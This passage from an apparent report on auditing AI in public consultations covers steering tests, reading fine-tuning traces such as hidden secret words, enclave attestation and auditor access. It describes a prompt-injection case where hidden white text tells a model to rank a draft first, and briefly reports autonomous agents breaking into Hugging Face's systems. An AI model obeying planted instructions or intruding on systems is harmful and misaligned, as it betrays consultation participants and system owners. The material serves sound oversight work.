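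An auditor who insisted on invariance would fail the predictor that serves blind participants better on average. But the more accurate predictor is wrong about every blind person who would approve of the pop-up, and it is wrong because it treats them as typical of their group. Activations can't settle whether that is acceptable. The consulting body has to decide, before the audit starts, which uses of group membership it will allow. It might adopt rules like these:

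| Situation | May the predictor use blindness? | How the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| The draft concerns pop-ups, and the person hasn't mentioned them | Yes, as far as it improves accuracy | Compares predictions with blind participants' real ratings |
| The draft concerns pop-ups, and the person has given a view on them | Hardly at all, because the person's own words should decide | Steers along "blindness" and checks that the rating barely moves |
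| The draft exempts small firms from the rule | No | Runs the same steering test |

The auditor also has to set the threshold in advance, for instance at 0.1 rating points per unit of λ, and calculate a separate score for each kind of draft, because opposite errors can cancel out in an average.

Building the vector would be difficult because texts by or about blind people often mention screen readers, so a "blindness" direction might also contain the objection to pop-ups. The steering test would then have the same flaw as editing a participant's disability out of her paragraph. A second vector, built from texts about blindness that don't mention software, would help separate blindness from the objection. The auditor could also test the predictor on a sighted web designer who makes the same objection. If it predicts a similar rating for the designer, it is probably responding to the argument.

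The auditor could test whether a dependence affects the published result by removing the blindness component from all 2,000 participants' activations and rerunning the selection rule. If the slate stays the same, the dependence probably had little effect on this consultation, even if it changed some individual ratings.

De facto white-box access is enough for this method, which would also work on a predictor that returns only a score, such as the one in the Habermas Machine.

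### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Steering audits require the auditor to name a concept first. When a developer has fine-tuned a model, an auditor with access to the activations of both the original and the new version can look for what changed without naming a concept. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this on 33 fine-tuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Twenty had been trained on false facts, such as bad advice on baking cakes. Six had been trained to give harmful advice, six to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one to express a love of cats.

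The researchers ran both versions of each model on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text. They recorded the activations on the first five tokens (words or parts of words) and averaged the differences between the versions. They interpreted the average difference by converting it into a list of related words, and by adding a magnified copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary questions. With the magnified copy added, a model trained on risky financial advice talked about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista.

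An automated investigator, built on GPT-5, used this material to guess what each model had learned. Another language model graded the guesses from 1 to 5:

| What the investigator had | Models with the broad purpose found (grade 2 or higher) | Models with most details found (grade 4 or higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 rounds of questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
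| 50 rounds of questions only | 39% | 1% |

The investigator without activation differences did worse even though it could question both versions of the model and compare their answers. For these models, access to internals helped far more than extra queries did, unlike in AuditBench's comparison of tools.

But a grade of 2 could mean only that the investigator had identified the topic. An auditor of a fine-tuned summariser already knows that it learned from consultation responses. It would be more useful to discover that the training examples favoured one side, which is closer to the level of detail the investigator found in 30% of models at best. An auditor who could read the training examples would not need to reconstruct them from activations.

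Minder and colleagues also found that the traces depend on narrow training. They think the models overfit by learning to activate a concept constantly because every training example contains it. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that carried the trace with the original model's values. Three models they tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts, and two of the three became better at predicting unrelated text.

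Broader training leaves weaker traces. The researchers detected little or no trace in models with general chat training and a weaker one in models adapted to a subject area. Mixing in unrelated text also weakened the traces, and the effect was significant with just one unrelated example for every ten training examples. With equal amounts of each, no investigator averaged better than grade 2. Some of these models had also learned the false facts less well, which may partly explain the weaker traces.

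A preference predictor for public input would probably fall between these cases. Its training examples would share a format, but they might cover anything from prisons to the voting age. The most visible trace would be "people giving opinions on policy". A slight bias towards business views in a few hundred examples might leave no readable trace. Developers also often mix in general text for good reasons, which can weaken any trace, so finding none is weak evidence that the training was balanced.

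The comparison also cannot be made when a department only writes prompts for a rented model, as the British teams did, because there is no fine-tuned version to compare with the original.

### Reports that cite irrelevant internal evidence

An auditor with good internal evidence still has to interpret it correctly. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write the audit reports. The task was to identify the duties, rights and exceptions in 60 passages from laws and other policy documents on AI. The model always received the passage, and Yoo varied the additional evidence in ten ways to produce 600 reports.

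The internal evidence came from another small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passages. It included labelled features from a sparse autoencoder, the words the model was predicting partway through its computation, and the effects of steering. Human reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. "Grounding" means the report tied its main claims to specific text in the passage. For misuse, a higher score is worse.

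| Evidence added to the passage | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key sentences from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from a different passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Reports written with internal evidence alone were about as correct as those with key sentences, but their grounding was worse in 53 of 60 cases. Two reviewers who scored the same 20 cases differed by about half a point on average for grounding, so the drop of 1.27 points is too large to be explained only by differences between reviewers. The misuse scores are less informative because reports without internal evidence had none to misuse, and all 60 scored 1.

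The reports with evidence from the wrong passage are the most worrying. Reviewers gave 39 of the 60 a score of 4 for correctness even though all 60 got the worst possible score for misuse. Only three of those 39 included a warning that their evidence might be weak. In one case, the passage covered confidentiality and complaints under Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms. The report described part of this correctly but cited internal evidence about transparency from another passage.

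The writer seems to have cited labels because they were easy to read. It cited 93% of the available sparse autoencoder labels when they came from the right passage and 96% when they came from the wrong one. A separate test gives another reason not to treat such labels as explanations. Yoo swapped activations between pairs of prompts to see which activations affected Gemma's answers to simple legal questions. The only clear effect was on questions about duties, in a few layers at the very end of the prompt, and it disappeared when Yoo changed the prompt's style.

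These results don't show that internal evidence is bad for audits in general. The reports were about what a passage meant, and the passage itself was available to read, so another model's internals had little to add. In an audit of a preference predictor, the predictor's own activations would be evidence about the system being audited. Yoo didn't test human auditors, and a larger language model might notice that the evidence came from the wrong case. Key sentences and internal evidence together also produced the most useful reports, though this may be partly because the combination contained about 23 items, compared with three for the key sentences alone.

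The experiment suggests some inexpensive checks for an audit of the chatbot consultation:

- The auditor writes the report twice, once with the blind participant's activations and once with the office worker's in their place. If the conclusion and the stated confidence don't change, the internal evidence didn't support them.
- A reviewer opens each citation and checks that it concerns the right participant, draft and model. Counting citations is no substitute, because reports with the wrong evidence had nearly as many as reports with the right evidence.
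- The auditor hides the readable labels in one version of the evidence. If a finding depends on a feature's label being "disability rights", someone has to check that the feature responds to that subject and affects the predicted rating.
- Every claim about what participants said cites their submissions, and every claim about how accurate the predictor is cites their real ratings.

Steering results need a similar control, because altering a model's activations in almost any direction may change its output. Minder and colleagues compared their traces with differences between randomly chosen activations from ordinary chats, rather than with random directions, which might barely affect the model and so make any real concept look important. An auditor could do the same with the predictor, and report that it is sensitive to blindness only if steering with blindness changes its output clearly more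 than steering with differences between arbitrary submissions.

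## Developers' confidentiality objections and the ways to meet them

An outsider can run a steering test only if the developer allows it, and developers often refuse. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe an unresolved dispute in which auditors ask for more access and companies cite trade secrets and privacy. Each objection applies to only some kinds of access, so an auditor who is told that something is confidential should ask what would leak and to whom.

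### Four reasons to refuse access

#### Trade secrets

A competitor who reads a company's selection rule or training method could copy in days what may have taken years to develop. Google raised this kind of objection in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who quote the remark, call it unsubstantiated. California's consumer privacy law requires businesses whose use of personal data poses significant risks to submit risk assessments, but, as Cen and Alur note, it explicitly exempts them from divulging trade secrets.

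The confidentiality objection applies to white-box and outside-the-box access. It mostly doesn't apply to query access, although Goyal and colleagues point out that people can use even ordinary queries to infer features of a model or train an imitation of it.

The confidentiality objection is weaker for a consultation than for most products, because the ministry, not the developer, holds the submissions, the theme labels and the officials' edits. Companies may also claim confidentiality for too much. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that calling a system's basic functions proprietary can interfere with the AI Act's transparency duties. The British government has published the code and prompt templates for Consult, so such a tool can work without secret instructions. A trade secret generally keeps its legal protection when the owner shares it in confidence, so the objection applies mainly to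 publication.

#### Theft of the weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and the developer can't get it back. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that weights represent a massive investment and that some models have dangerous uses. They know of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

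The risk of theft is a strong reason not to give auditors a copy of the model. It is not a reason to refuse analyses that run on the developer's servers, or to withhold prompts, logs and selection code, which contain no weights. The danger also depends on the model. A stolen general-purpose model might help someone write malicious software, while a stolen preference predictor that returns a number from 1 to 5 would mostly help a campaign group test draft submissions.

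#### Participants' privacy

People who answer a consultation may reveal their politics, health or employer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data about political opinions and health. Cen and Alur add that EU regulators may handle personal data only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The blind participant who mentioned her screen reader to influence a rule about chatbots may not want a stranger to read that paragraph next to her name.

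Her objection counts against giving auditors access to submissions, ratings and logs. It can also count against letting them query the model or see its weights if the developer fine-tuned the model on submissions, since people have extracted training data from models through queries alone. It doesn't justify withholding the prompts or the selection code. The ministry could also use the web form to ask whether each person agrees to let an independent auditor read their submission and contact them later.

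#### Submissions written to exploit the prompt

Public bodies have their own reason for secrecy. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers an agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. If applicants know the scoring criteria and how the model tends to score proposals, they can tailor their proposals to the model instead of proposing better research.

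The chatbot ministry has a similar problem. If its prompt includes the instruction "pay particular attention to personal experience", a campaign group that knows this could give each of its 300 members an invented anecdote to submit about a reminder that ruined their day. The summary might then present annoyance as the main finding.

The risk that people will tailor their submissions to the prompt is a good reason not to publish it while the form is open, but not a reason to keep it from the auditor. An auditor who has the prompt can add 300 invented anecdotes to a test copy of the submissions and see how much the summary changes. Without it, they would have to guess which tricks to try. Once the form has closed, nobody can write a new submission, so the ministry can publish the prompt unless it wants to reuse it.

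The ministry can commit to a prompt in advance by publishing a hash of the file that contains it. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the file, and changing even one word of the file changes the hash. When the ministry publishes the file after the deadline, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Someone could guess a short prompt and test the guess against the hash, so the ministry should add a long random string to the file before computing the hash.

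| Objection | Access it counts against | Access it leaves largely untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Weights, code, prompts and training records | Queries, and records that belong to the ministry |
| Theft of weights | A copy of the weights | Queries, analyses on the developer's servers, prompts and logs |
| Participants' privacy | Submissions, ratings and logs; also the model, if submissions were in its training data | Prompts and selection code |
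| Exploiting the prompt | Publication while the consultation is open | Confidential access for an auditor; publication afterwards |

### Interfaces, secure rooms and contracts

Casper and colleagues divide the safeguards into technical, physical and legal. On the technical side, they propose giving auditors de facto white-box access through an interface that runs their analyses on the developer's servers. In a steering audit of the chatbot predictor, the auditor would send the direction for "blindness" and get back the altered ratings.

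Developers have offered limited forms of access without handing over the model. OpenAI, for example, let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an interface. A steering audit needs much more flexible tools, and Casper and colleagues describe designing them as an open research problem. One proposal gives auditors a mock model and mock data, so they can write and debug their tests before the developer runs them on the real model and data.

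Withholding the weights file isn't enough to protect the weights. If the interface reports that one activation is 2 and that its product with the next weight is 0.6, the weight must be 0.3. An auditor who collected enough such pairs could rebuild the model. But a small subset of the weights would probably reveal little of value. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting the developer object to a particular request and having someone else decide.

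A secure room lets auditors work more freely. They use the developer's computers on its premises, where they have full white-box access but cannot take the weights away. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. The main drawback is the staff time and travel required, which would be hard to justify for every local consultation.

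A visit to the developer's offices doesn't guarantee much access. In July 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation at OpenAI, in which three researchers spent six days at the company's offices and could examine only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A consultation auditor who accepted similar terms might learn a lot about the logs and still be unable to test the predictor.

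Contracts can deter leaks without reducing what the auditor may examine. Financial auditors sign confidentiality clauses, receive training in handling sensitive information and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that, under similar rules, AI auditors might be no more likely to leak than a developer's own staff. Employees may even be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from their competitors.

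A confidentiality agreement can hide bad results, so the ministry's contract should let the auditor publish the findings, the tests behind them and a list of refused requests. The developer could check a draft for secrets, but an independent person should decide any dispute over what to remove. Otherwise the developer could withhold the predictor's error rate for blind participants by calling it a business secret.

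### Redacted and aggregated submissions

The usual way to protect participants is to remove names, addresses and employers. An auditor can still compare most theme labels with the text, or look for the screen-reader objection in the summary, but can't test whether the model gives extra weight to one company's staff without knowing who works there. Redaction also takes work because identifying details appear in free text, and Attard-Frost's complaint about the Canadian data suggests that governments can miss some.

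The ministry could hide more by releasing only aggregated results, such as the predictor's accuracy for each group, without anyone's answers. The auditor could then check the arithmetic and the sample sizes, but not whether the ministry chose sensible groups. If the ministry withheld any figure based on fewer than 20 people, it could still report one figure for 200 blind participants. But if it divided them evenly among 16 regions, each region would have only 12 or 13 participants, and it would have to withhold every regional figure.

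A better method is to send the auditor's code to the data. Trask and colleagues mention MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI on records that never leave the institution holding them. The ministry could run the auditor's script in the same way and return group averages. The auditor would choose the groups and the calculation, and the ministry would check that the script doesn't print anyone's paragraph. Someone would still need to read a sample of the original submissions, because averages can't show that an argument is missing if nobody thought to count it.

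### Proving which model ran

None of these safeguards establishes whether the audited model produced the published slate. Auditors can settle much of this question with secure hardware. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it.

The chip also holds a secret key from its manufacturer. When the enclave starts, it computes hashes of the software it has loaded and signs them with a key that depends on this secret. An outsider can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compare the hashes with the expected ones, a process called remote attestation. If the ministry had run its consultation this way, the auditor could identify the exact model file that ran. A version label like the one in Consult's transparency record, which turned out to belong to Azure's interface, can't identify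 that file.

#### A test on a closed commercial model

Trask and colleagues used an enclave to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without showing Google the questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supplied prompts on hazards such as cyberattacks and self-harm, taken from a part of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark that no model had processed. Only the enclave received both the weights and the encrypted prompts, and it sent the answers to AVERI. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own prompts. An earlier pilot in 2024 had used five test items on GPT-2, a small, old model.

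Trask and colleagues cite a computing overhead of less than 5%, and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacles. Hiding the questions from the developer would also make it much harder for the developer to doctor its answers.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the protection had gaps. Their design requires any hidden code to use only approved operations that can't send data out of the enclave, but converting all of Gemini's code was too much work, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also couldn't build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Half of the paper's 30 authors work at Google. The pilot shows that two organisations can run such a test, but an auditor would still have to trust Google at several points.

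AVERI saw only the model's answers, so this was black-box access with private questions. An enclave could also run a steering audit if both sides approved the code, but the pilot didn't include one.

#### What a hash can't show

Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that checking the hash of a closed program shows only that a program with that hash is running, not what it does. The paper proposes running the audit in an enclave too. The enclave tests the hidden file and signs a certificate that contains the results and the file's hash. If the ministry's enclave later reports the same hash, the results apply to the model it used.

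*Attestable Audits* (2025) had proposed a related design for safety benchmarks, in which users receive proof that an answer came from the audited model. Imamura's much smaller working example runs a security scanner on a Python script. It shows that a certificate can be produced, but not that the whole chain works for a large language model.

A genuine certificate can still be misleading, because a developer may run many audits and show only the best one. If a poor predictor has a 50% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it will pass at least one about 97% of the time. The auditor should therefore choose the test before seeing any results and ask for the results of every attempt.

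Attackers can also forge attestations. Imamura cites researchers who extracted the signing keys from current secure hardware by tapping the connection to its memory with equipment costing under a thousand dollars. They needed physical access to the machine, so Imamura recommends a neutral host with no reason to cheat. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service.

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a computation was done correctly, which anyone can check without seeing the hidden data or trusting the chip. A developer could use one to prove that a secret model with a published hash gave the blind participant a 4. According to Bicakci, producing such proofs takes too much computing for language models with tens of billions of weights. Researchers have produced them for some neural networks, so a small preference predictor is a more realistic candidate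 than the model that drafts the statements.

#### A signed record for each run

Bicakci's design for grant agencies comes closest to what a consultation needs. Nobody has built it, but the parts would fit the chatbot ministry:

1. The ministry records a hash of every submission as it arrives.
2. Software converts the submissions to plain text, removes hidden characters, and logs anything suspicious.
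3. An enclave loads the approved model, prompt and scoring rules, and signs their hashes.
4. The model runs, and the enclave signs a record that ties the submissions, the set-up and the output together, with the time.
5. The auditor compares the record with a list of approved hashes that the ministry published beforehand.

The second step deals with hidden instructions. A participant might attach a document with white text on a white background that instructs the model to rank a certain draft first. Stripping invisible text removes this instruction but not one written in visible text. A filter for visible instructions will also flag legitimate comments. Someone who writes "ignore the industry's complaints and give children's safety the highest priority" is addressing the ministry, though the sentence looks like a command to the model. Bicakci's design logs suspicious passages instead of removing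 them silently, so an auditor could look for such mistakes.

The signed record would also expose human editing. If the enclave signed "let users switch off the rest" but the ministry published "consider user preferences", anyone with the record could see that someone had changed the text after the model wrote it.

The attestation record can't reveal a submission that never entered the log. The ministry could send each participant a receipt containing the hash of their submission, so they could check whether the log includes it. The record also doesn't show that the result was fair. A predictor that stereotypes blind participants will still produce a valid signature, and Bicakci cautions that attestation can't certify a decision as good. The ministry would have a conflict of interest if it kept the list of approved hashes, so an independent body should hold the list.

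### When more data can replace access

If a developer still refuses, the auditor may be able to do without some of the access. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks to act as auditors and varying the networks' size, how many queries they could send and how much of the audited model they could see.

More queries helped most in estimating a fairness gap, the difference between two groups' average predictions, in simple yes-or-no models. With a reasonably large auditing network, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Seeing the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. An auditor who wants to know whether the predictor expects different ratings from blind and sighted people should therefore negotiate for more queries before asking for activations.

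The results were different for detecting dishonest answers, where the developer sometimes replied with the model's answer to another input. Goyal and colleagues measured how often the auditing network would rate a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. With only yes-or-no answers, it did so 50% of the time, no better than guessing, however many queries it sent. Adding the model's raw score raised the average by 8 percentage points, the last internal layer by another 6 and the first by another 5, so even full access left it at about 69%. These models took only five numbers as input, so the figures don't carry over to a language model, but they suggest that extra queries are a poor substitute for deeper access when the auditor doubts the answers themselves.

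The experiments also covered lie detection in four large language models. Nearly all the benefit of internal access came from the layer closest to the output, and a developer might be more willing to reveal one layer's activations than all of them. But the detectors learned to recognise one type of lie and did much worse on others, where the same measure fell from 99% to an average of 67%. A small amount of access that worked in one audit may therefore not be enough in the next.

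### What auditors can demand

Article 92 of the AI Act, set out on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, lets the EU's regulator, the AI Office, examine a general-purpose model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, if the information the provider has already supplied isn't enough. The office can also examine a model to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. A provider that refuses access can be fined.

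Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may request access to the source code, the weights and the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can ask for every level of access the provider's employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluation, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the questions.

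Outside experts may do this work for the Commission, but they must keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper security. The Commission also considers any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The Act's general duty of confidentiality, set out on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* page, covers trade secrets and source code in particular. EU law therefore controls who sees the material and what they do with it, but does not treat secrecy as a reason to refuse the regulator.

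These powers would rarely help someone auditing a consultation. They belong to the Commission, so a university researcher or a participant can't use them. They cover the general-purpose model a department rents, but not the department's own prompts, filters and edits. A summary that leaves out screen-reader users is also unlikely to count as a risk to the whole Union.

The Act has separate duties for "high-risk" uses, including systems meant to influence elections, referendums or how people vote. A tool that summarises consultation responses probably falls outside that entry. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, draft Commission guidelines make the intended purpose decisive, so having officials check the output wouldn't exempt a tool. Even a high-risk classification would mainly require an assessment by the provider or an approved body, and wouldn't give every interested outsider access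 to the system.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to the government itself. Cen and Alur report that federal institutions must complete an impact assessment, with 51 questions about risk and 34 about reducing it, before using an automated decision system. They must also test for unintended bias. The directive's original 2019 text also requires the government to keep the right to access and test proprietary components for an audit, and to authorise outside parties to review them. These rights are very close to what a consultation auditor needs. But the directive concerns systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone receives a benefit. Sorting comments on AI strategy doesn't involve such a decision, so the government could argue that the directive didn't apply to ISED's pipeline.

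California's SB 53 is narrower still. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, which Goyal and colleagues describe as narrowly defined around death, injury and catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face didn't trigger this reporting requirement.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, the news agency ANI reported. These evaluators might examine a model that a government rents, but they would have no reason to see the ministry's prompts or its participants' ratings. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators, who have deep access, with a larger body of outside auditors, who have less access but more independence. A consultation would usually have to rely on an outside auditor.

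For most consultations, the best way to secure access for auditors is through the purchase contract. The ministry can refuse to buy a model that nobody may audit, but it has much less influence once it has built its pipeline around that model.

### An arrangement for a closed model

Suppose the chatbot ministry rents both its drafting model and its preference predictor from one company. The ministry writes its own prompts and selection code. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe a principle in the Act that would suit this case: more sensitive information goes to a smaller audience, under a duty of confidentiality. The contract could divide the material like this:

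| Who sees it | What they see |
|---|---|
| Everyone, when the form opens | A description of the pipeline, the names and dated versions of the models, and hashes of the prompts and selection code |
| Everyone, after the form closes | The prompts and code, the unedited slate beside the published one, and the auditor's report with a list of refused requests |
| The auditor, but not the public | All 2,150 submissions, including the 150 the filter discarded; the 80,000 predicted ratings; the signed record of the run; the list of judgments used to train the predictor; and the results of tests on the predictor's internals |
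| Nobody outside the developer | The weights, the training code and the general training data |

The ministry and the developer would keep the records they already hold. The auditor should withhold from both only the list of participants who will be asked to rate the new drafts. If the developer knew who they were, it could improve the predictions for those people alone.

The audit would begin with the signed record. If its hashes match the approved list, the auditor knows which models and prompts produced the slate. The auditor would then read the 150 discarded submissions and a sample of the rest, and ask participants who agreed to further contact to rate the drafts. Real ratings from enough blind and sighted people would show whether the predictor served both groups equally well. None of this requires the company to reveal anything about its models' internals.

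Investigating the blind participant's complaint that the predictor stereotyped her requires white-box access. The auditor would write a steering test and try it on a mock model, and the company would check that the code returned only ratings. The test would then run in an enclave on a neutral host. With 11 steering settings for each of 2,000 people, one draft would produce 22,000 ratings. The auditor would learn how strongly "blindness" affects the ratings without seeing the model's weights or activations.

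If the company thought the ratings revealed too much, an independent adjudicator named in the contract could decide whether group averages would be enough. With only the averages, the auditor could make a finding about blind participants in general but not about her, and would have to report her complaint as unresolved.
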